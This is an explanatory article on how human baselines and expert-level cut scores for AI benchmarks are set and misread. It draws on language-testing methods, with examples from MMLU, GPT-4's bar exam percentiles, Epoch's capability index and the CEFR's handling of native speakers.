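# Human baselines and expert-level cut scores for AI benchmarks: methods from language testing

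## What a human baseline and a cut score each tell us

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Each separately scored question or task is an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it answers correctly. A score of 74% is hard to interpret by itself, since the test may have been easy and a person might have done better. Developers therefore often report a human score alongside the model's, or announce that the model has reached "human level" or "expert level".

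A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks that the model faces. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, describes the usual method. A large sample of people complete the tasks under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The researchers also need to state the reference population, which is the whole group they want the baseline to represent, such as all the licensed doctors in a country. The sample is the much smaller group who answered the items, and it may not represent that population. For example, thirty doctors from one teaching hospital may differ from the country's doctors as a whole.

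A human baseline shows how well people do on a benchmark. Calling a score "expert level" suggests that it is good enough to count as expert, which testing people does not establish. Someone has to describe what a good-enough performer can do, then work out which score on the test corresponds to that description. Testing specialists call the description a performance standard and the score a cut score. Standard setting is the documented procedure for deriving the cut score from the performance standard.

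### The expert figure in MMLU

The MMLU benchmark shows how easily human baselines and cut scores get mixed up. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%.

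The paper gives two human figures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. This is a baseline in the ordinary sense, a score from people who took the test. The second figure, an "expert-level" accuracy of about 89.8%, is an estimate, and no panel of experts took the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues combined accuracy figures from the exams that the questions came from, using a real candidate at the 95th percentile, who scored higher than 95% of test takers. For the medical licensing exam, this was around 87%. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess".

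The two figures are 55 points apart, so a model can easily score between them. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, scored 43.9%, nine points above the people the researchers measured and a little under half of the expert estimate. The paper still concluded that models fell short of the expert level in every subject and that "for all subjects it is subhuman", where "human" can only mean the estimated expert.

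The 34.5% shows how well a group of unspecialised crowd workers did, and it is useful mainly as evidence that most people cannot answer these questions. The 89.8% roughly estimates the combined score if a very strong candidate from each exam answered that exam's share of the questions. No single person is that strong in all 57 subjects, and not all of the candidates were experts. For example, the high-school psychology items resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at school, so a test taker at the 95th percentile is a very good pupil rather than an expert.

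The estimate was still good enough for its original purpose, which was to give readers a rough idea of how much room for improvement remained. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) later called 89.8% a "threshold" and, because Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, presented it as the first model to achieve "human-expert performance" on MMLU. The margin is 0.24 points, or about 34 questions in a test set of 14,079. An estimate that rests partly on guesses is unlikely to be accurate to a quarter of a point. More important, the report used a guess about how well strong candidates do as a cut score, although nobody had first written down what an expert should be able to do.

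On the medical exam, a passing score can be far below a score that ranks near the top. According to *Scores & Transcripts*, the page on which the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) explains its results, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the items correctly to pass. The pass mark is based on a specified level of proficiency, not on a fixed share of candidates passing or failing. On broadly similar material, it takes about 87% to rank near the top. The 60% figure can't be applied directly to MMLU, because the MMLU items are practice questions and the real pass mark varies between versions of the exam. But a reader told only that a model had scored 80%, below "expert level", would be unlikely to guess that a human candidate with that percentage on the real exam would have passed comfortably.

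*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, has separate rules for the two kinds of figure. Developers who ran a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Those who did not should explain why and, if they relied on expert judgement instead, describe how they obtained it. Under rules like these, the 34.5% and the 89.8% would appear in different parts of a report.

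### Ranks and descriptions

The 87% and the 60% reflect two ways of interpreting a score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares the score with other people's scores, while a criterion-referenced interpretation relates it to what the person can do.

The gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, is norm-referenced. Contestants can score up to 42 points, seven for each of six problems. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) limit medals to half the number of contestants unless two thirds of the jury approve more, and require golds, silvers and bronzes to be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. If half the contestants win a medal, about one in twelve therefore wins gold. Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) records 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes among 666 contestants in 2026. About one contestant in twelve still won gold,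 but the total of 349 medals was sixteen more than half the number of contestants, so two thirds of the jury must have approved it.

The score needed for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad changes from year to year. The Olympiad's *Results* lists the gold boundary as 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives 29 for 2026. A contestant with 29 points would have won gold in 2024, silver in 2025 and gold in 2026. Moving the boundary is reasonable because some papers are harder than others, and a fixed boundary would favour contestants in easy years. The boundary is norm-referenced, so a medal shows a contestant's position in that year's field rather than a fixed level of mathematics. In 2015 the jury began to vote on the boundaries using charts of how many medals each option would award, with the scores hidden,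 to discourage members from voting in their own contestants' interest. When an AI developer reports a "gold-medal" score, the claim is about where the model would have placed among several hundred selected school pupils in a particular year.

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, or CEFR, is the standard example of levels defined by description. The Council of Europe published it in 2001, and language schools and examiners now use it well beyond Europe. It has six levels, from A1 for beginners up to C2, and lifelong-learning.lu's *CEFR* page explains that it describes them in positive statements that begin "I can ...". A speaker at A1 can introduce themselves and answer simple questions about where they live. The Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume* has since updated the 2001 descriptions and added a level below A1. The descriptions don't depend on how other learners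 perform, so if every learner in a country improved enough, all of them could reach B2, the fourth level.

The terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of a score, and one test can support both. James Popham, who spent much of his career in educational measurement on this distinction, calls it a mistake to apply the labels to tests themselves in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. Suppose a class has studied 250 difficult words and a pupil spells 90% of a representative selection correctly. The criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation might place the same pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how everyone else did. The Olympiad also supports both interpretations. A contestant who wins no medal still receives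 an honourable mention for scoring a full seven points on any one problem, however many others solved it.

Popham traces the distinction to the work of the psychologist Robert Glaser, who introduced the idea of criterion-referenced measurement in 1963. During the Second World War, Glaser had tested trainee bomber crews, where ranking applicants made sense because the aim was to pick the best for a limited number of places. He later worked on teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to full marks, and ranking near-perfect scores is of no use to a teacher. Benchmarks on which all the recent models score close to the maximum have much the same problem.

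### From a description to a number

A company that wants to use its English test to certify people at CEFR level B2 has to find out how many points a B2 speaker would earn on it, because the CEFR levels don't come with scores. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), a review of one family of methods for doing this, distinguishes choosing a standard from setting a cut score. Choosing a standard is a policy decision about what counts as mastery, or as readiness for the next course or for life outside school. Setting a cut score applies that policy to a particular test. Ricker notes that people confuse the two because they seldom do one without the other.

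Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for the American testing organisation ETS, gives an example from the US national school assessment. A "proficient" fourth-grade reader, aged nine or ten, understands a text's overall and literal meaning, draws inferences from it, and connects it with their own experience. That description applies whichever reading test the pupils sit, but the cut score has to change with the test, because the same pupil will get more points on an easier one. One test may also need several cut scores. Zieky and Perie imagine a university that admits graduate students who are not native speakers of English. Its English department may reasonably require more fluency than its mathematics department, and a compromise between the two might suit neither. A cut score always depends on the purpose it is set for, which a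 label like "expert level" leaves out.

Sources use these terms differently. A glossary from the US National Academies Press defines a performance standard in terms of a cut score or a range of scores, which merges the description with the number. It is useful to keep the two separate, because a critic may accept the description but dispute the number, and different evidence bears on each objection.

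A cut score also expresses the combined judgement of the people who set it, known as judges. According to Zieky and Perie, there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel with a perfect method could find. Judges cannot ignore norms, because what we think a person should be able to do depends partly on what we think people can do. Nobody would require a three-minute mile for proficiency in physical education, for example. Zieky and Perie would therefore rather give judges good data on real performance than leave them to rely on private impressions. A baseline's proper role is to keep the judges realistic by providing such data, but they still have to decide what level of performance to require.

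### Why language testing, and an example to work with

Universities and immigration authorities turn applicants away over a language score, and an applicant who falls one point short has good reason to ask how the cut score was set. Language testers have therefore long had to turn phrases as vague as "independent user of the language" into cut scores they can defend. They have also argued for decades over whether the "native speaker" is a sensible standard of comparison, and that debate bears on the use of "the expert" as a standard for AI. Zieky and Perie advise documenting a cut-score study as though someone will have to reconstruct and defend every part of it long after the participants have forgotten the details.

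Professional licensing bodies face similar pressure. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) program typically reviews each pass mark every three years. For a recent review of Step 1, one part of the exam, USMLE reports that its committee considered recommendations from independent panels of physicians and educators held in September and October 2024, along with surveys of medical school faculty, state licensing representatives and examinees. AI benchmark builders have managed with much less review, perhaps partly because they face no appeals from test-takers.

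A hypothetical benchmark has 100 short questions on contract law, each worth one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. In a typical question, a buyer accepts a seller's offer by email but changes the delivery date, and the test-taker must state the legal effect of the email. The developer wants to know whether a model has reached the level of a "competent practising lawyer". To turn that label into a performance standard, someone would have to write down what such a lawyer can do, for example recognise when an apparent acceptance is a counter-offer, or say which remedies are open to a client after a breach.

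Suppose forty practising lawyers take the test and average 70, and the model scores 73. The developer can fairly report that the model beat the lawyers' average, but cannot set a cut score for competence from these results alone, because they don't show whether the lawyers are competent. If all forty are competent, then with a cut score of 70, about half of them would be wrongly classed as incompetent, so the right cut score must be lower, possibly much lower. If most of them have not worked on a contract since law school, the right cut score could be higher than nearly all of their scores.

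## Which population "human level" refers to

The developer of the contract-law benchmark compared its model with forty practising lawyers. It could have tested law students, or adults randomly chosen from the electoral roll, and claimed "human level" at a much lower score. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that "human" is an ill-defined class to compare a machine with, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. The phrase "human level" is vague on its own, but a developer can remove most of the vagueness by naming the comparison group.

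Suppose a later version of the model scores 75 out of 100, while adults in general average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and practising lawyers average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. The model's score is (75 − 50)/15 = 1.67 standard deviations above the adult average and (75 − 70)/10 = 0.5 standard deviations above the lawyers' average. If both groups' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the model is at the 95th percentile of adults and the 69th percentile of lawyers.

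The developer could truthfully advertise either figure. But the model would need about 86 points to reach the 95th percentile among lawyers. An average lawyer, with 70 points, is at the 91st percentile of adults, so a high rank among the general public on a specialist test is weak evidence of expertise.

### The candidates

The widest population is everyone alive. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose it as the reference because researchers usually test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers in rich Western countries. As a result, "human level" means something different on every benchmark, and a single fixed reference would make the results comparable. The main drawback is that nobody has given a benchmark to a representative sample of humanity, so researchers have to estimate how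 one would score. The world's population also includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, AI may meet that standard more easily than one set by educated, healthy people.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. The sample is meant to be broad enough to show the range of human ability. It is limited to educated adults because the researchers also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which require knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and finish developing in adulthood. This group resembles the "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI* (2025), but is easier to verify because researchers can check whether someone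 has a diploma.

In the United States, the education rule excludes few people. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reproduces Census Bureau figures showing that 9% of adults aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma in 2022. The DeepMind proposal doesn't name a country, and in one where most people leave school earlier, the same rule would select an educated minority. The rule also suits general abilities such as memory and attention much better than specialist knowledge. Most adults with a diploma have never studied contract law, so a model that beats them at it has not achieved much.

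*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. It calls a system "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. For writing in English, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction keeps the comparison meaningful across very different tasks, because a model gets no credit for writing better Finnish than people who don't know the language.

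Someone has to decide who has the skill, and that decision requires its own cut score. The model with 75 points is roughly an Expert if every adult who has signed a lease counts as skilled in contract law, but Competent if only lawyers count. Morris and colleagues switch between the two kinds of group. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing. They also chose not to propose a benchmark, so whoever builds one will have to decide who belongs in each skilled group.

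For claims about work, the natural comparison is with people who do the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a definition, common in expert surveys, that requires a machine to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The institute specifies professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar does not rise as they start to work with better AI.

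An employer choosing between a person and a system needs this kind of comparison. It is expensive because professionals charge for their time. Members of the same profession can also do very different work. A lawyer who drafts shipping contracts, for example, may not have looked at an employment contract for twenty years.

The most demanding comparison is with the top performers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes a "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether anyone could still do what the system does. However, the best score in a sample depends heavily on how many people took the test. With the lawyers' distribution above, the best of ten lawyers would score about 85 on average and the best of a hundred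 about 95. The DeepMind researchers considered requiring a model to match the highest human score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

The choice of population should follow from the claim. A developer who wants to claim that a model performs at the level of a competent practising lawyer has to test practising lawyers, because a comparison with the general public doesn't support that claim.

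### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the 298 for most of the analysis and asked which test takers GPT-4 had outscored.

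The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for this one. Martínez found a possible source in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. They had used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, and the February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

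Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. Converted to the uniform exam's scale, the median score was about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on the July chart. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart available.

Even the July group includes people retaking the exam, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* therefore gives separate estimates for first-time candidates and for those who passed. Martínez had no published score distribution for either group. For first-timers, Martínez assumed normally distributed scores with an average of 287.6 and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. Martínez then removed every simulated score below 270, the most common pass mark. The paper calls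 the remaining group "qualified attorneys".

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among candidates who passed.)

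GPT-4 drops from the 62nd percentile to the 45th because the second figure excludes first-timers who failed. The two figures together imply that about 31 of every 100 first-timers fail. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, so it outscored only 31 of the 69 who passed.

The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 VnExpress news report. The 90th percentile may well be accurate for February candidates in Illinois, but OpenAI's readers could not have known that "test takers" might mean a group consisting mostly of people who had already failed. The July figure, which comes from a published chart, better answers the question most of those readers probably had in mind.

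The 45th percentile depends on more assumptions, and "qualified attorneys" is too broad a label for the group, whose members have just passed an exam they recently prepared for. Nobody tested lawyers ten years into practice, who might do much worse on the same questions because they have forgotten whatever they don't use, or might do better on the essays.

### Estimating a score for the whole world

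When a sample differs from the population in a known way, survey researchers often correct for it by post-stratification. They divide the sample into groups, average the scores in each group, and weight each average by the group's share of the population.

Suppose 200 American adults take the contract-law test. The 150 with a university degree average 60 points and the 50 without one average 44. The unweighted average, 56, is too high an estimate for the country because three quarters of the sample have degrees. *Have We Reached AGI?* reproduces Census figures showing that 37% of American adults aged 25 and over have at least a bachelor's degree. Weighting the two groups by those shares gives an average of 0.37 × 60 + 0.63 × 44, or about 50.

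Post-stratification works only if the sample includes people from every group and those people resemble the rest of their group. If the sample had contained nobody without a degree, there would have been no score to multiply by the 63%. Someone without a degree who volunteers for a test of contract law also probably knows more law than most people without degrees, and weighting by education can't correct that.

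For the world population, many of the groups are empty. Romero and colleagues fill the gaps with a language model's estimates, which they call "LLM-assisted post-stratification". They start with items for which they know how often people succeed. Most come from PISA and TIMSS, two international surveys of school pupils; ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests; and UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69. A language model then rates how much each item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. The model follows published rubrics, so its ratings describe what an item requires regardless of who answers it.

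The next step is to extrapolate from the test-takers to the world population. One sample prompt contains a PISA question in which pupils use a formula linking step length to steps per minute to work out the walking speed of a man called Bernard, whose steps are 0.80 metres long. Of the 15-year-olds who took the question, 19% answered correctly. The prompt describes these pupils, reports the 19%, and lists ways in which the rest of the world differs from them, such as age, health, access to education and forgetting after school. It then asks for the probability that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would answer correctly.

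Romero and colleagues call this probability p and convert it into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

Each one-point increase in difficulty divides the share of people who can solve an item by the base B. With a B of 10, an item that everyone can solve has a difficulty of 0, one that one person in ten can solve has a difficulty of 1, and one that one in a hundred can solve has a difficulty of 2. If the language model's estimate for Bernard's walk were 5%, the difficulty would be 1.3.

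They then compare these difficulties with the demand ratings to find a suitable base for each ability. For "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task, the base is about 32, so about one thirty-second as many people succeed at each successive level. For comprehension and expression, the base is only 1.6. Without adjusting the scales, reaching level 4 would therefore be rare for volume but fairly common for comprehension and expression.

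The whole procedure depends on p, and Romero and colleagues could check the extrapolation only where they already knew the true success rate. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or the pupils of one country, and asked for the success rate of the whole sample. On the ICAR items, the models' average errors ranged from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, clearly better than the 6.8-point error from assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup.

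The models helped much less on TIMSS, where the content and the countries vary more. Their errors ranged from 12.1 to 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the subgroup's unadjusted rate, and three of the five did worse than that rate. All five were also worse at ranking the items by difficulty. Their estimates had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.66 with the true success rates, while the unadjusted rates reached 0.79.

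The results also varied by country. For a cluster that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates. For a second cluster, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates contained almost no information about which items were harder. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets predictably worse as cultural distance from the English-speaking world increases. That predictability is useful, but the method is meant to describe the whole world, and most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

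The check was also easier than the real task, because everyone in the "whole sample" had taken the test and the subgroup was part of that sample. An estimate for the world has to cover small children, the very old and people who never went to school, and there are no results to compare it with. Estimates for the world differ widely between language models. On the TIMSS items, DeepSeek v3.1's were on average 9 points away from the pupils' actual success rates, while GPT-5 Chat's were 43 points away, so the two models' estimates must differ by at least 34 points on average.

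A language model's estimate of how people who never took the test would score is not a human baseline, because nobody measured their performance. Romero and colleagues get scores this way, whereas ordinary post-stratification uses measured scores and takes only the weights from outside the sample. Like the 89.8% "expert" accuracy on MMLU, such an estimate may be useful if readers know where it came from.

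They defend the choice by comparing their scale to the metre or the degree Celsius, where the original choice of reference matters little as long as everyone uses the same one. The comparison works for the scale as a unit, because researchers could use it to compare two models or two groups of people even if every p were somewhat wrong. But the scale appeals because level 2 means "one person in a hundred", and that statement is false if the estimates are wrong. A developer who uses such a figure should at least call it an estimate, name the language model that produced it, and show how much it changes with a different model.

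### Human groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They admit that the resulting numbers mean little by themselves, and that it isn't clear what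 GPT-5's capability of about 2.6 amounts to.

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give the numbers a meaning by entering groups of people into the calculation as if they were models. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* put the "Average Human" (mostly crowd workers) at 0.55, the "Skilled Generalist" (someone with an advanced education in a different field) at 1.54, the "Domain Expert" at 2.54 and the "Top Performer" at 4.53. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2.54, and the lab concluded that leading models had passed domain experts on technical and scientific benchmarks in 2025.

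Some labels that sound like populations are based on very few people. Most groups had two to four scores. The Skilled Generalist's 40% on a set of hard mathematics problems came from one doctoral student in computer science. Two of the Domain Expert's three scores came from specialists who answered graduate-level science questions, and the third was the estimated 89.8% for MMLU.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The lab removed eight of the 38 because their makers had designed them to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those eight included, the Average Human ranks above the Domain Expert. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests on which AI models did badly, and the formula assigns high capability to groups that score well on such tests. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests, and few had scores on the tests that were easy for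 people, which would have raised their ranking.

A reader of the lab's post objected that the claims could not be true in any ordinary sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The reader thought the labels obscured a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had scored below the leading models. This supports a claim about accuracy on certain closed-ended questions, and the original post had warned that benchmark results don't show that a model can replace experts at work. Readers can still take "Domain Expert level" to mean that it can, and a label that named the people and the test would avoid this.

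The lab revised its approach in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (late August 2026). It called putting people and AI on a single scale "arguably quite objectionable" and used four scales instead, including one for abstract puzzles and one for scientific knowledge. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test taker and benchmark had a score, too few for the calculation to settle on one answer. The lab therefore assumed that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, so the data did not have to produce that ranking. It also added a weaker assumption that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The best models had probably passed the Average Human on abstract puzzles in the six runs, but not in the four.

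Some of the human baselines also changed groups between March and August. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on the hard mathematics problems, moved from Top Performer to Domain Expert. The 89.8% for MMLU moved from Domain Expert to a new group, "High School Top Performer", which better fits how Hendrycks and colleagues calculated it. A model that scored 90% on MMLU would therefore have matched the Domain Expert baseline in March but only the High School Top Performer baseline in August.

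## Idealised reference groups: the native speaker, the expert and the well-educated adult

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab could relabel MMLU's 89.8% because the figure is an estimate of how strong candidates would do, and several labels fit such an estimate. These labels often refer to an idealised reference group, which people describe by how its members ought to perform rather than how a sample of them performed.

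Language testers have argued for decades about an idealised reference group, native speakers. *The Native Speaker in Applied Linguistics*, by the linguist Alan Davies, describes the native speaker as a widely used benchmark for knowledge of a language and concludes that the concept is "both myth and reality". Real native speakers of English are easy to find and test, but it is harder to find one who fits the description at the top of a rating scale, where the native speaker is at ease in every situation and always finds the right word.

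### Native speakers in language scales

The US government grades its employees' foreign-language skills on the Interagency Language Roundtable scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 5, a person speaks as well as a highly articulate, well-educated native speaker. To award this level, an examiner has to imagine such a speaker and decide whether the candidate matches them. The two adjectives are evidently there because native speakers differ, but the level's short name, "functionally native proficiency", omits them.

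The first edition of the CEFR (2001) described a B2 speaker as fluent enough to make "regular interaction with native speakers quite possible without strain for either party". Whether a conversation is a strain depends partly on the native speaker, since a patient neighbour may enjoy one that would frustrate a busy bank clerk. McNamara, in *Managing Learning*, argues that the wording of these levels matters because test developers now take it as the definition of what their tests should measure. Governments have also written CEFR levels into immigration law.

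Kremmel, Eberharter and colleagues (2023), in *The CEFR Companion Volume*, identify other mentions of native speakers in the 2001 edition of the CEFR. One scale was titled "Understanding a native speaker interlocutor". A self-assessment statement for C2 had learners declare that they wrote so well that native speakers need not check their texts, although many native speakers would welcome a check of their own. The same edition stated that C2 did not imply native-speaker competence and was meant to describe "highly successful learners". According to Kremmel and colleagues, even well-informed researchers concluded from the individual descriptions that C2 did imply native-speaker competence.

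The 2020 companion volume to the Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* states that C2 has "no relation whatsoever" to an idealised native speaker. It removed the term "native speaker" from 16 descriptions at the B and C levels, by Kremmel and colleagues' count. The Council of Europe explained that the term had become controversial since 2001.

| Level and activity | 2001 wording | 2020 wording |
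|---|---|---|
| B2, fluency | regular interaction with native speakers | regular interaction with users of the target language |
| B2, conversation | others behave as they would with another native speaker | others behave as they would with another proficient speaker |
| C2, formal discussion | at no disadvantage to native speakers | at no disadvantage to other participants |
| C2, listening | fast native speed | fast natural speed |

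The Council of Europe also softened some absolute statements to better reflect what C2 learners can do. In 2001 it described C2 listeners as having "no difficulty" with any kind of spoken language, but in 2020 as understanding "virtually" any kind with ease.

The new wording is fairer to learners but sometimes vaguer. Referring to "another proficient speaker" explains little in a scale that defines proficiency, and a candidate may be at no disadvantage to the other participants in a meeting only because they all speak the language badly. Test developers have to settle such details themselves, which Kremmel and colleagues see as an advantage. In one listening description, "less familiar variety" replaced "non-standard accent or dialect", and which varieties are familiar depends on where the candidates will use the language. A test for nurses in Glasgow, for example, could reasonably include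 Glaswegian patients.

Learners can also go beyond C2. In 1977 the linguist David Wilkins proposed a seventh level, which the working party left out because it was beyond the scope of mainstream education. The researchers who developed the 2001 descriptions later met students of interpreting and translation at the University of Lausanne who were clearly above C2. Some people who learned a language at school can therefore exceed the level that employers often call "native".

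### What happened when native speakers took the tests

American universities use the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) to check the English of foreign applicants. Angoff and Sharon (1970), in *A Comparison of Scores Earned on the Test of English*, gave it to 71 native speakers in their first year at a state university in the western United States. On all five parts, the students scored well above the average of 34,774 foreign applicants. Their scores were very close together, with most near the top and a few lower. Of the 270 items, 253 were easier for the Americans than for the applicants.

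These students' average score on the English section of the ACT, a college admissions test, was only at the 29th percentile of college-bound school leavers. The correlation between their TOEFL and ACT English scores was 0.64, so differences on one test accounted for about 41% of the variation on the other (0.64² = 0.41). Angoff and Sharon concluded that TOEFL distinguishes well between foreign applicants and poorly between native speakers, as its designers intended.

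Clark (1977), in *The Performance of Native Speakers of English on the Test of English*, gave newer versions of TOEFL to 88 native speakers about to finish a college-preparatory course at high school. Their scores were also bunched near the top.

The two studies show that American school leavers bound for college found TOEFL easy, but not that native speakers are equally good at English. A test on which most people score close to full marks hides differences in their ability. Neither sample included people who had left school early, so the studies reveal little about native speakers in general.

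Native speakers did less well on a Dutch test in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Foreign applicants to Flemish universities have to pass one of two officially recognised language tests, one of which is the ITNA. Local school leavers are exempt because the universities assume their Dutch is good enough. Fifty final-year pupils from ordinary Flemish secondary schools took the ITNA's computer test, which covers reading, listening and language in use, and some failed. Pupils from multilingual or poorer homes seemed to have the most trouble.

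Fifty pupils are too few for a reliable failure rate, and some may not have tried hard, since they didn't need the certificate. It is also debatable whether everyone from a multilingual home counts as a native speaker of Dutch. But a researcher who excluded those pupils for doing badly would be protecting the assumption that native speakers pass.

Deygers found that some foreign students in Flanders who had failed an entrance test managed quite well in their studies, so a failing score doesn't prove that a pupil's Dutch is too weak for university. The tests also included tasks that matter little to first-year students, while university courses required reading and listening skills above B2, the level the universities expected. But the pupils' results do show that the universities require foreigners to reach a score that some local students can't.

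### Basic and higher language cognition

The linguist Jan Hulstijn offers an explanation of why native speakers perform similarly on some tests and differently on others. He distinguishes basic language cognition, in which native speakers hardly vary, from higher language cognition, in which they vary a great deal. Following an everyday conversation in one's first language depends mainly on basic language cognition. Reading and writing typically belong to the higher kind, which depends on education, occupation and what people do in their spare time.

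An educated learner may therefore do better than a less educated native speaker in one respect and worse in another. A Finnish lawyer who reads English contracts every day may summarise a clause more accurately than an English plumber who rarely reads long documents, but the plumber will probably be quicker to catch a muttered joke. *An Individual-Differences Framework for Comparing Nonnative With Native Speakers* (Hulstijn, 2019) also lists how multilingual a person is among the factors that produce such differences, which may be relevant to the Flemish pupils from multilingual homes.

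The theory fits the results so far. Many separate, easy items, like those in the early TOEFL, mostly test what native speakers share, while academic tasks depend on schooling. But the American and Flemish studies also differ in language, country, decade and difficulty, and any of these might explain part of the contrast. Angoff and Sharon provide a cleaner comparison because the same 71 students took two tests. The students' scores were nearly indistinguishable on the test for foreigners and below average on the test for native speakers.

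The theory also risks being circular. If basic language cognition means whatever all native speakers know, native speakers can't vary in it, and no result could count against the theory. To avoid this, researchers have to list the words and structures that count as basic before they test anyone. Hulstijn proposed drawing up such a list from evidence in *The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (2014), and finding out which CEFR levels native speakers can reach. He suspects many could not reach the top, because the higher levels of such scales partly measure intellectual ability and education.

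Some communication requires skills that people do not learn by growing up with the language or from a general education. Elder, McNamara and colleagues describe a study of radio communication between pilots and air-traffic controllers in Korea in *Interrogating the construct of communicative competence in language assessment contexts*. A researcher surveyed 300 pilots and 100 controllers, interviewed 22 of them, and played six recordings of unusual or dangerous situations to three experienced pilots and five controllers. The listeners blamed some of the confusion on people who lacked professional knowledge or did not use the standard phrases. Pilots who explained too much did not necessarily help either, because the person they were talking to had other urgent tasks.

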